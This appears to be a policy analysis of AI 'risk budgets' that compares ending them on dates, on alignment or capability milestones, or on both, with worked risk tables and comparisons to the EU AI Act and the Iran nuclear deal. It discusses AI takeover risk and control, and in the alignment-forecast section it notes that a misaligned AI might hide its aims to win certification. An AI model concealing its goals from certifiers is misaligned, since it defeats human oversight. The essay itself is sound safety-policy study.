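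This position is consistent, because if the danger doesn't fall, the argument for a milestone implies that the budget shouldn't end. But its supporters need to explain what people would do with the time, since waiting doesn't solve alignment by itself. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter suggests using the time to raise human intelligence. One of the plan's authors replies that raising it across the population would be very unlikely even 60 years from now. The same author thinks the world could prepare in other ways, such as by improving public understanding of AI or putting the burden of proof on developers. The position also depends on the halt lasting, and agreements between great powers often don't.

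Others make the condition easier. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's preferred version of Plan S, under which development could resume "once the world has had several years to think about things" and has planned a safe way forward. This requires a plan rather than a result, so governments could satisfy it by agreeing on a document. It is also close to a date, because it includes a wait of "several years".

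Plan A lets developers build top-expert AI before anyone has solved alignment, and then uses it to work on the problem. If the control measures hold, this makes the later conditions more likely to be met, because far more researchers will be working on them. If the measures fail, the plan will have caused the catastrophe that the conditions were supposed to prevent. The AI Futures Project says it is uncertain. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the project thinks people should favor a complete shutdown more strongly the more they expect a deal to last and the less they expect more capable AI to help with safety. One of the plan's authors says in the same online discussion that the shutdown "might even be better than Plan A."

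In Bostrom's models, the wait ends at a higher level of risk when safety progress is slow. In a simpler version without tests, if a system starts at 95 percent risk and safety work halves that risk every year, the best policy is to wait until it is about 4 percent. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best policy is to launch at about 60 percent, because each further year of waiting reduces the risk so little. This policy may be reasonable for someone who counts only the interests of people now alive, but it can't serve as a risk budget, because it allows the most risk when safety research is going badly.

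How much people lose while a condition goes unmet depends on the level at which AI development stops. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo argues that even AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. Plan A pauses at a much higher level, and in its scenario the paused world is rich enough for countries to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. People could wait at that level for a long time without giving up most of what they hope to get from AI. But AI systems at the level of top experts are also more dangerous to keep running than today's, so a long pause there would use up a risk budget faster.

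## The case for combining a date with a milestone

A date can end a risk budget while AI is still dangerous, and a milestone may never arrive. A rule that uses both can reduce either problem, depending on how it combines them. The budget can end when the first of the two arrives, or it can stay in force until both have. Or the date can trigger a review, in which officials must look at the evidence but the budget continues unless they decide to end it.

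Suppose the regulator lifts the limits on companies when the horizon ends. An "earlier of" rule can then lift them even if the milestone hasn't been met. That may be acceptable to someone who thinks a slowdown will collapse within a decade or two anyway, or who mainly fears a permanent ban. A "later of" rule can keep the limits for years after the danger has passed, and forever if the milestone is never met. It suits someone who thinks ending too late would be expensive but ending too early could be catastrophic.

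A review date favors the terms already in force. Under the main text of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (German Federal Foreign Office, 2015), for example, ministers were to meet at least every two years to assess progress and take decisions by consensus. A single government could therefore block any change and leave the existing terms in place. A review can still be useful if it makes officials publish evidence that they would otherwise ignore.

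### A milestone in five years and a date in ten

Suppose the date is ten years away and the milestone arrives after five years on average. Suppose also that the milestone's arrival time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of reaching it in the next month stays the same until someone reaches it.

The chance that the milestone takes longer than ten years is e^(−10/5), or 13.5 percent. Under "earlier of", the budget therefore ends on the date in 13.5 percent of cases and on the milestone in the rest. Its expected end is after 5 × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 4.3 years. The earlier and later of two times add up to the same total as the two times themselves, which here averages 10 + 5 = 15 years. The expected end under "later of" is therefore after 15 − 4.3, or about 10.7 years.

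Both rules can end the limits years away from the milestone. Under "earlier of", the limits end an average of five years before the milestone when the date comes first. Under "later of", the milestone comes first in 86.5 percent of cases, and the limits then outlast it by an average of 6.6 years.

Changing the date affects the two rules very differently:

| Years until the date | Chance that the date comes first | Expected end, "earlier of" | Expected end, "later of" |
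| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 67.0% | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 5 | 36.8% | 3.2 years | 6.8 years |
| 10 | 13.5% | 4.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 15 | 5.0% | 4.8 years | 15.2 years |
| 20 | 1.8% | 4.9 years | 20.1 years |

Under "earlier of", moving the date from ten years to twenty cuts the chance of ending with the milestone unmet from 13.5 to 1.8 percent and adds only about seven months to the expected wait. Under "later of", a minimum of two years adds only about four months to the expected five-year wait for the milestone alone, and it gives outsiders time to check a milestone that someone declares in the first few months.

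A rule could end the budget at the milestone, but never before year two or after year twenty. The budget would last about 5.3 years on average, close to the average for the milestone alone. This is probably the best argument for combining dates with a milestone, since the dates would rarely matter much unless the milestone came suspiciously early or extremely late.

But the argument depends on the milestone being reachable. If there is a 20 percent chance that nobody will ever reach it, a ten-year date comes first in 31 percent of cases and a twenty-year date in 21 percent. With that same 20 percent chance, a budget that ends at the later of the date and the milestone has an infinite expected length. A twenty-year backstop also works only if governments can keep the limits in place that long, which Alexander doubts for an agreement between the United States and China. The exponential distribution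 is a simplification, because under it the expected remaining wait for the milestone is as long after nine years of research as on the first day.

### Dividing up the budget

A budget that can't last longer than ten years is easier to divide into yearly limits. Under an "earlier of" rule, a regulator with a 10 percent budget could allow a risk of about 1.05 percent a year and be sure that the total risk would stay within the budget. If the milestone came before the ten years were up, the companies would leave some of the budget unused.

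Under the "later of" rule, no constant annual allowance can guarantee that risk stays within the total budget, because the horizon has no maximum length. For the budget to last long enough in 95 percent of cases, it would have to cover 15 years, at about 0.70 percent a year. For 99 percent of cases, it would have to cover 23 years, at about 0.46 percent a year. A regulator who allowed 1.05 percent a year would use up the budget in ten years, and would need a plan for the 13.5 percent of cases in which the milestone had not been reached by then.

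### When the date arrives and the milestone has not

A default rule determines what happens if the date arrives, the milestone is unmet, and nobody has agreed on anything else. It can let the limits lapse, keep them in place, or end the companies' permission to run any further risk.

If the limits lapse on the date, they end at the date or the milestone, whichever comes first, and anyone who wants to keep them longer has to win a vote before the date.

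If the limits continue, the date serves as a review date and the budget ends on the milestone. EU law has a similar rule for some of the European Commission's powers to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which revised the Act, these powers last five years and then renew for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the powers at least nine months before the end, which gives Parliament and the Council about six months to read the report and decide whether to object. Either institution can also revoke the powers at any time. A risk budget could use the same timetable, although the EU rule renews the Commission's power to act rather than a limit on companies.

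If the limits continue after the tenth year, a company may go on running a risk of 1.05 percent a year, and its total risk can exceed the 10 percent cap. Legislators who want to keep both the limits and the cap need the strictest default, which allows no further risk. A US government shutdown is similar, in that an agency must stop most of its work when Congress doesn't renew its funding in time.

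A numerical example illustrates the effect of each default. Suppose a 10 percent budget runs for ten years at a constant hazard rate, and the rate without limits would be 0.05 a year. Suppose also that reaching the milestone ends the danger and, as before, takes five years on average.

| What happens after year ten if the milestone is unmet | Total risk when the milestone is late | Total risk averaged over all cases |
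| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits lapse | 28.0% | 6.8% |
| Limits continue | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| No further risk | 10.0% | 4.4% |

On average, the choice of default changes the total by only about two percentage points, because the milestone usually arrives in time. When it doesn't, letting the limits lapse nearly triples the risk the budget allowed. Legislators who expect to reach the milestone well before the date may therefore give the default little thought, even though it will determine the outcome in the worst cases.

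The last row assumes that companies can stop all risk, which would be difficult because they would have to shut down any dangerous model already running as well as cancel training runs. A halt in the United States alone would also last too long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up, whereas in this example a late milestone is another five years away on average. A strict default is therefore much more believable in an international agreement than in American law alone.

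A strict default gives companies a strong reason to finish the safety work before the date, but also to press for an extension as the date approaches. Faced with a similar deadline, Congress often passes a short funding extension to avoid a shutdown. If everyone expects an extension, the strict default works like one under which the limits continue.

### The EU drops a trigger and keeps the dates

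The European Union recently considered combining a date with a milestone and decided against it. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems have duties under the AI Act, including requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software used in hiring or law enforcement, and a year later for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

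By late 2025 the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were behind schedule, and some governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start of the duties to the "availability of measures in support of compliance", such as standards and official guidelines. The Commission would decide when these measures were adequate, and the duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products.

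The Commission also proposed backstop dates to limit how long this flexibility could last. Whatever the state of the standards, the duties would begin by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for products. They would begin earlier if the waiting period after the Commission's decision ended before those dates.

This trigger starts duties, whereas a risk budget's trigger ends a limit, so "earlier of" has the opposite effect. An early date in a risk budget can remove protection before the danger has fallen, while the date in the Commission's proposal guaranteed that protection would begin even if the standards never came. If that date had come too soon, the burden would have fallen mainly on companies, which would have had to comply without knowing exactly how.

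Critics objected that the trigger made the start date hard to predict. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, an article from a civil-society project on digital policy, warned that businesses would face "a moving target" because the Commission could start the countdown early. The Commission would also have certified some of its own work, since the measures it would assess included its guidelines.

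Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both rejected the trigger and turned the backstop dates into fixed starting dates. The Council took this position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, and its press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the reason as "predictability and legal certainty". Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that both institutions worried the Commission's version would leave companies unsure when the rules would take effect.

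The final law keeps both dates. It attributes the delay to the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and it calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time. The condition for starting the duties has become a task for the Commission, and the duties will start even if the Commission doesn't finish it.

Parliament and the Council gave up fairly little by dropping the trigger. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the law appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later. If the Commission had certified the measures the day the law took effect, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months before their fixed date, and the duties for products about a year before theirs. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to stand-alone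 systems, because the backstop date would have arrived before the six-month wait ended.

The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be objective but worried about its effect on fundamental rights. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt from them until their design changes significantly, so a company can gain by releasing a system just before the date.

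The original date of August 2026 was also fixed, and legislators moved it by 16 months because the preparations weren't ready. So the standards influenced when the duties would start even though the law contained no milestone. The legislators finished six days before the original date. If they had taken a week longer, the duties would have begun without the standards, at least for a while. Limits on AI that lapse by default could expire because of a similar delay.

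The argument from legal certainty is therefore weaker for a risk budget. Companies would like to know when limits will end, just as they like to know when duties will begin, but ending a risk budget at the wrong time could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. Starting the EU's duties at the wrong time costs money or delays a protection that legislators can still introduce. The Commission estimated that its whole package of changes would save between €297 million and €433 million.

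### Iran's Transition Day

The nuclear deal with Iran is a closer comparison, because it used both a date and a milestone to decide when to lift restrictions. *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the timetable. The first sanctions relief depended only on a milestone. It came on Implementation Day, once inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had verified that Iran had taken the agreed steps, such as removing centrifuges.

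The next stage, Transition Day, was to come eight years after the deal took effect, or when the IAEA reported that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, "whichever is earlier". The European Union would then end more of its sanctions, the US government would ask Congress to repeal others, and Iran would seek to ratify an agreement giving inspectors wider access. Under OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 contract, some of Microsoft's rights would likewise end in 2030 or when a panel verified artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

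This arrangement gave Iran a reason to cooperate, because satisfying the IAEA inspectors could bring sanctions relief years sooner. It also assured Iran that the inspectors could not delay that relief forever. The other governments risked having to lift sanctions while the IAEA still couldn't rule out undeclared nuclear work.

When the eight years ended in October 2023, the IAEA had not reached its conclusion. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran had since exceeded the deal's enrichment limits and restricted inspections. Annex V promised that the European Union's sanctions would end on that date, but they would remain in force unless the EU repealed them. The EU could therefore keep them by not acting, and it did so, citing Iran's violations.

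The UN measures, by contrast, were to expire on their own ten years after the deal took effect, unless the earlier UN sanctions had returned by then. Governments that wanted to keep pressure on Iran therefore had to act before October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the process for restoring the old sanctions that August, and the sanctions returned in late September, about three weeks before the deadline. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. On 18 October, according to the encyclopedia entry *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran announced that the deal had ended after ten years. The parties disagreed about whether the restrictions had ended, even though the date was fixed, because expiry also depended on a condition.

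An AI agreement could copy Transition Day by relaxing some limits after eight years or when inspectors verified an alignment result, whichever came first. It would need to specify whether those limits ended automatically or only when governments acted. It could also stagger its end dates, as the Iran deal did. Transition Day lifted only some of the sanctions, and Iran's main enrichment limits were to last another seven years or so. Similarly, an AI agreement could lift the limits on running existing systems more cheaply or in more places on a set date, but keep the ban on training more capable ones until the milestone was met.

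## How uncertain AI timelines affect each kind of end

A 10 percent risk budget doesn't restrain companies until a regulator converts it into a yearly limit on what they may do. If the budget ends on a date, the conversion needs only simple arithmetic, but a milestone also requires a forecast of when it will be reached, and forecasts of AI progress differ by more than 20 years.

### Total risk with a fixed end and with a random end

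If the hazard rate is a constant h per year and the horizon lasts a fixed T years, the cumulative hazard is hT and the total risk is 1 − e^(−hT).

If the horizon lasts until a milestone, nobody knows its length τ in advance. The total risk, as seen on the first day, is the average of 1 − e^(−hτ) over all possible lengths, weighted by their probabilities, or 1 − E[e^(−hτ)], where E denotes the average.

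Calculating the total risk requires an assumption about when the milestone is likely to arrive. The simplest is again the exponential distribution, under which the milestone arrives at a constant rate μ and takes 1/μ years on average. The probability density of its arriving at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that no catastrophe has happened by then is e^(−ht). Multiplying the two and integrating over all t gives μ/(h + μ), the chance that the milestone comes before any catastrophe. The total risk is the remainder, h/(h + μ). For example, if μ is nine times h, the total risk is 10%.

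### Ten percent over ten years

If a 10 percent budget ends after exactly ten years, the hazard rate h can be at most −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05 percent a year. If the budget ends on a milestone that takes ten years on average, μ is 0.1 and h can be at most about 1.11 percent a year. The uncertain end allows slightly more risk each year for the same average length.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. If a curve rises more and more slowly, its average height over several points is lower than its height at the average point. Total risk rises this way as the horizon gets longer, because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. At 1.05 percent a year, the first decade adds 10 percentage points of risk, the second adds 9 and the third adds 8.1. Ending five years early therefore removes more risk than ending five years late adds. If the horizon is equally likely to last five years or 15,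 the total risk is 5.1 percent or 14.6 percent, which averages 9.9 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent for a horizon of exactly ten years.

The effect of uncertain timelines grows with the hazard rate. Under the AI Futures Project's sample limit of 1 percent per company per month, three companies would create a combined risk of 42 percent over an 18-month takeoff. If the takeoff's length followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the combined risk would average 35 percent.

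The lower average risk is little reason to prefer an uncertain end. It is lower only because a catastrophe would probably have happened before the later months of a very long takeoff, so those months can add little risk. One takeoff in 20 would last about 54 months or longer, and the total risk by then would be 80 percent.

### Why long delays still break the budget

A milestone that takes ten years on average takes more than 30 years in 5 percent of cases. To keep total risk within 10 percent in the other 95 percent of cases, a regulator could allow only 0.35 percent risk a year. That is less than a third of the 1.11 percent a year that would keep total risk to 10 percent on average.

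The right allowance depends on what the legislators meant by a cap. On the first day, the total probability of catastrophe is an average over the possible milestone dates, so an allowance of 1.11 percent a year meets the 10 percent budget exactly. But with that allowance, the total passes 10 percent if the milestone takes longer than about nine and a half years, which happens in 39 percent of cases. It reaches 20 percent if the milestone takes 20 years and 28 percent if it takes 30. Legislators who had promised the public a 10 percent cap would have trouble explaining in year 20 that they had meant an average over all the possible dates.

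The more uncertain the arrival time, the further apart the two allowances get. All four horizons in this table last ten years on average:

| What ends the budget | Yearly allowance if the total must hold on average | Yearly allowance if it must hold in 95 percent of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A date ten years away | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Four results in succession, each taking 2.5 years on average | 1.07% | 0.54% |
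| One result that takes ten years on average | 1.11% | 0.35% |
| One result that is equally likely to be easy (five years on average) or hard (15 years) | 1.14% | 0.30% |

If nobody knows whether the result is easy or hard, each year without it makes it more likely to be hard. After ten years without it, the chance that it is hard rises from 50 to 79 percent, and the expected remaining wait from ten years to about 13. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expects something similar to happen with the project's forecasts of AI capability. If the milestones start to look further away, the team may become less confident about when they will arrive, because the uncertainty will spread over more years.

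The allowance that works on average also depends on the forecast being right. If the regulator expects the milestone to take ten years on average but it takes 30, an allowance of 1.11 percent a year produces a total risk of 25 percent. If the forecast is otherwise right but there is a 20 percent chance that nobody ever reaches the milestone, the total is 28 percent, because a constant hazard rate eventually makes catastrophe certain if the milestone is never reached. Any constant allowance above zero, however small, would leave the total above 20 percent. The regulator would need an allowance that shrinks towards zero, or a backstop date.

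### If the hazard rate rises with capability

The hazard rate for AI is unlikely to stay constant while AI improves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI becomes more dangerous as it improves, because stronger AI is more likely to act on unintended aims and harder to control. In the model, AI also speeds up AI research. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, so at full speed capability rises slowly at first and very fast at the end.

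A simpler example is enough to show how this affects the budget. Suppose the hazard rate doubles every five years, and the regulator chooses only its starting level:

| How a 10 percent budget ends | Constant hazard rate | Starting rate if the rate doubles every five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a date ten years away | 1.05% | 0.49% |
| On a milestone that takes ten years on average, if the total must hold on average | 1.11% | 0.19% |
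| On the same milestone, if the total must hold in 95 percent of cases | 0.35% | 0.02% |

By Jensen's inequality, ending on the date now gives a lower total risk on average. With a starting rate of 0.49 percent, the first decade adds 10 percentage points to the total, the second adds 31 and the third adds 48, so a late milestone adds far more risk than an early one removes. At that starting rate, a budget that ended on the milestone would have an average total risk of about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for one that ended on the date.

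Total risk accelerates as long as the hazard rate's yearly percentage growth exceeds the hazard rate itself. If the hazard rate is around 1 percent a year, growth of 3 or 4 percent a year is enough. The small advantage of an uncertain end therefore probably doesn't apply to AI, unless regulators stop capability from rising.

If capability is held at one level, the hazard rate also stops rising, and the constant-rate figures are a better guide. In Gan's model, a pause removes the step risk of training stronger AI, but the state risk of running existing AI continues throughout the pause.

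If all the danger were step risk, a budget that ended at a capability level would not need a forecast of when AI would reach that level. A budget that ended on a date would still need one, because the speed of progress would determine how many dangerous steps companies took before then.

### Disagreement about the hazard rate itself

Estimates of the danger from AI vary far more than the allowances in these tables do. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent.

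If the experts' 3 percent is right and the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 10 percent budget would last more than 250 years at that rate. It would last about six weeks if a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk over 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example. The tournament's figure is for extinction and the project's is for AI takeover, but that difference probably explains only a small part of the gap.

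The essay argues that governments should not base policy on such numbers, because no past event is similar enough to learn from and no theory can replace the missing data. If so, assessors could not tell whether a company was running a risk of 0.35 percent or 1.11 percent a year, and a regulator could not enforce the difference. The same objection applies to a budget with a date, since assessors would still have to check the 1.05 percent.

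### When the danger outlasts the date

With a fixed date, a regulator can calculate the allowance without forecasting how long the safety work will take. But if the danger lasts 30 years and companies keep running a risk of 1.05 percent a year after a ten-year date, the total risk over the 30 years is 27 percent. Only the first 10 percentage points count against the budget.

Dates and milestones therefore both fail when the safety work takes much longer than expected. If the budget ends on a milestone, the counted risk keeps rising and everyone can see when it passes 10 percent, whereas with a date the count stops at 10 percent while the danger continues. If the duration of the danger follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years, the danger outlasts a ten-year date in 37 percent of cases.

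A budget that ends on a date slightly too early can leave out most of the danger if the hazard rate is rising fast. Suppose the rate doubles every six months during an 18-month takeoff. A budget that ended after a year would leave out the last six months, which contain four sevenths of the cumulative hazard.

The date can also be too late. If the danger ended after three years, a 10 percent budget could have allowed about 3.5 percent risk a year, and companies held to 1.05 percent would have used less than a third of the budget. They might have developed useful AI more slowly than the budget required.

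### Forecasts of AI capability

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain why the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier in November 2026. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They attribute part of that increase to AI's help with the research, and calculate that this help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

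Other forecasters expect to wait longer. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo that month in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Digg reported an estimate in November from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports one from Demis Hassabis, who heads the company. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) gives the view of Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board.

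These forecasts concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI so useful for coding that a company would sooner fire all its software engineers than give it up | Team members' medians range from 2027 to 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely during 2027 |
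| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI, with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
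| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century |

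Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. An AI could match a typical person at most cognitive tasks years before it outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers at their own jobs. But Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed even when answering the same question, about AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance of such AI before 2029 at more than 50 percent.

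A ten-year budget that starts now would end in December 2036. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the whole takeoff will probably fall within it. A regulator who knew this could save the allowance for the takeoff and permit a risk of about 7 percent a year for 18 months, instead of 1.05 percent a year for ten years. If the panel's medians are right, the budget will probably end a decade or more before the most dangerous AI exists, and companies will have kept to a limit only during the safer years.

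Recent experience counts against the later dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is only modest evidence about 2047, since people could underestimate progress over 18 months and still be right about how long it takes to automate every office job. The panel also answered before METR published its estimate.

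### When the forecast changes

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029, but by November the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027.

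A regulator who based the allowance on forecasts like these would have to keep changing it. Suppose a 10 percent budget ends on a milestone that forecasters expect in five years, and the regulator sets the allowance at 2.22 percent a year to keep the total to 10 percent on average. After three years the milestone has not arrived, and forecasters now expect it to take another ten. The companies have already run a risk of about 6.5 percent. To keep the total to 10 percent on average, the regulator would have to cut the allowance to 0.39 percent a year. Companies that had planned around the old allowance would object, and the regulator would be under pressure to find a forecast that permits a higher one.

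Very long delays may also be more common than the exponential distribution implies. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead put the chance of fully automated coding at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. An exponential distribution that gave 60 percent by the first date would give about 90 percent by the second, so Halstead's forecast made a delay past January 2035 about twice as likely. Halstead has since moved to earlier dates.

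The project's forecasts, like Christiano's, also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Pacing postpones a capability milestone, so a regulator could not simply use the project's median as the expected length of a budget that ended on one. The regulator would have to estimate the allowance and the horizon together.

### Forecasts of a verified alignment result

The table has no forecast of when someone will verify that an AI system is aligned, and a capability forecast can't substitute for one. The dangerous period begins when dangerous AI arrives and ends when people can make it safe. Faster AI progress makes the period begin sooner, but it ends sooner only if AI also speeds up safety work, and nobody knows how productive that work will be. If dangerous AI arrives two years earlier but the alignment result doesn't, the danger lasts two years longer.

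Kokotajlo's remarks in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) come closest to a forecast of an alignment result. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year and isn't sure that a decade would be enough. Kokotajlo says people will probably solve it if governments carry out Plan A really well, but expects that in reality people won't solve it in time. Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for particular years and doesn't specify what evidence would count as a solution.

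According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A regulator cannot get an arrival rate for the formula from this estimate, because it is only about whether today's methods will work.

Kokotajlo's range is too wide to be much help either. If an alignment result takes one year on average, a 10 percent budget allows a hazard rate of 11 percent a year. If it takes ten years, the budget allows 1.11 percent, and if it takes 30 years, 0.37 percent. To choose between these rates, a regulator would probably have to commission a forecast of a verifiable event, such as a named certifier approving a named class of AI systems after agreed tests.

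Forecasters could give yearly probabilities for an event like that. But Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so the certifier could approve it while it was still dangerous. The 10 percent total in the worked case assumes that the danger ends when the horizon does. If the certifier approves a system too early, the total would understate the risk even if forecasters predicted the approval date perfectly.

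## Whether a limit on risk and a limit on delay can both be kept

A government that slows AI development may want to limit the delay as well as the danger, because a rival could overtake it during a long slowdown. Whether it can do both depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer. If each month of research helps a lot, a short delay is enough to keep the danger low, but if it helps only a little, meeting the same limit on danger could take years. Nobody has measured how much a month of research helps, and the government has to write its rules before it knows whether it can keep both limits.

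The November 2026 model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives an idea of how productive safety research would have to be to keep both limits. The risk ceiling caps the hazard rate at any moment, and the limit on delay caps how late AI may reach any level of capability. The model's horizon is the takeoff period, which ends at a capability milestone, and the limit on delay sets the latest date for that milestone.

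### How the model works

An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The total doubles every six months regardless of the rules. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. Takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months, when AI is most capable and improving fastest.

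Safety research builds up knowledge that cuts the hazard rate of every later model by the same proportion. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan chose this figure by assuming that a one-year pause at the start of takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which is the AI Futures Project's guess at what regulation could achieve. Gan calls the figure the fitted productivity and measures other values against it, so a productivity of 0.5 means that each month of research produces half as much knowledge.

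The ceiling for the whole industry is a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month. Split among three companies, that is about 1.6 percent each, not far above the AI Futures Project's sample limit of 1 percent. No capability level may arrive more than 12 months late, because the project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. Takeoff must therefore finish within 30 months. Gan counts the two limits as guaranteed only if they hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

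### The least productivity that could be enough

Gan finds a minimum in four steps:

1. The final AI has to be under the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, merely running it would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve that rate about 5.8 times.
2. Learning has a top speed. Moving all computing power into safety research multiplies its share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest grows with the square root of the share. At the fitted productivity, each halving then takes about 2.9 months.
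3. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months. The time it needs is inversely proportional to productivity, so productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

At productivity *a*, the company needs at least ln(2.82/0.0492)/(0.236*a*) months, where 0.236 is the most that a month of research can add to safety knowledge at the fitted productivity. A regulator who cannot rule out a productivity of 0.5 therefore cannot guarantee both limits under any rule. A productivity above 0.57 may not be enough to keep both limits either, because the calculation assumes the company spends all 30 months on safety research and none on building the final AI.

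### Learn, then replay

Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy keeps both limits if productivity is at least 0.69. For 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and its AI gets no more capable. It then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research, and customers get none until takeoff ends in month 30.

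Learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69. At the fitted productivity it leaves 2 percent, compared with 75 percent for full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but they lose all of it in the first two years, and a company that depends on its customers' payments might not survive that.

Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the service value lost under the policy. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and then give customers about 39 percent of its computing power. The loss would fall to 4.1 percent of five-year service value, although the risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent rather than 2 percent. Gan leaves open whether any policy can keep both limits when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

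Learn-then-replay assumes that lessons from early AI will still protect people from much stronger AI. If half of that knowledge went out of date during takeoff, the policy would need a productivity of 1.07. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 for much the same reason.

Waiting for better models to study can mean pausing too late. Suppose that half of the knowledge goes out of date and that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. A one-year pause then reduces risk most if it starts in month 9, leaving a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. But no one-year pause would keep the final AI under the ceiling, whenever it started. If the ceiling were three times as high, only a pause that started between months 13.5 and 15.8 would work. Researchers would learn too little during an earlier pause, and the company would already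 have exceeded the ceiling before a later one.

### Why a ceiling is a poor substitute for a budget

A hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling and the cap on delay together therefore guarantee only that the total risk stays below 77 percent, which is no better than the 75 percent risk at full speed.

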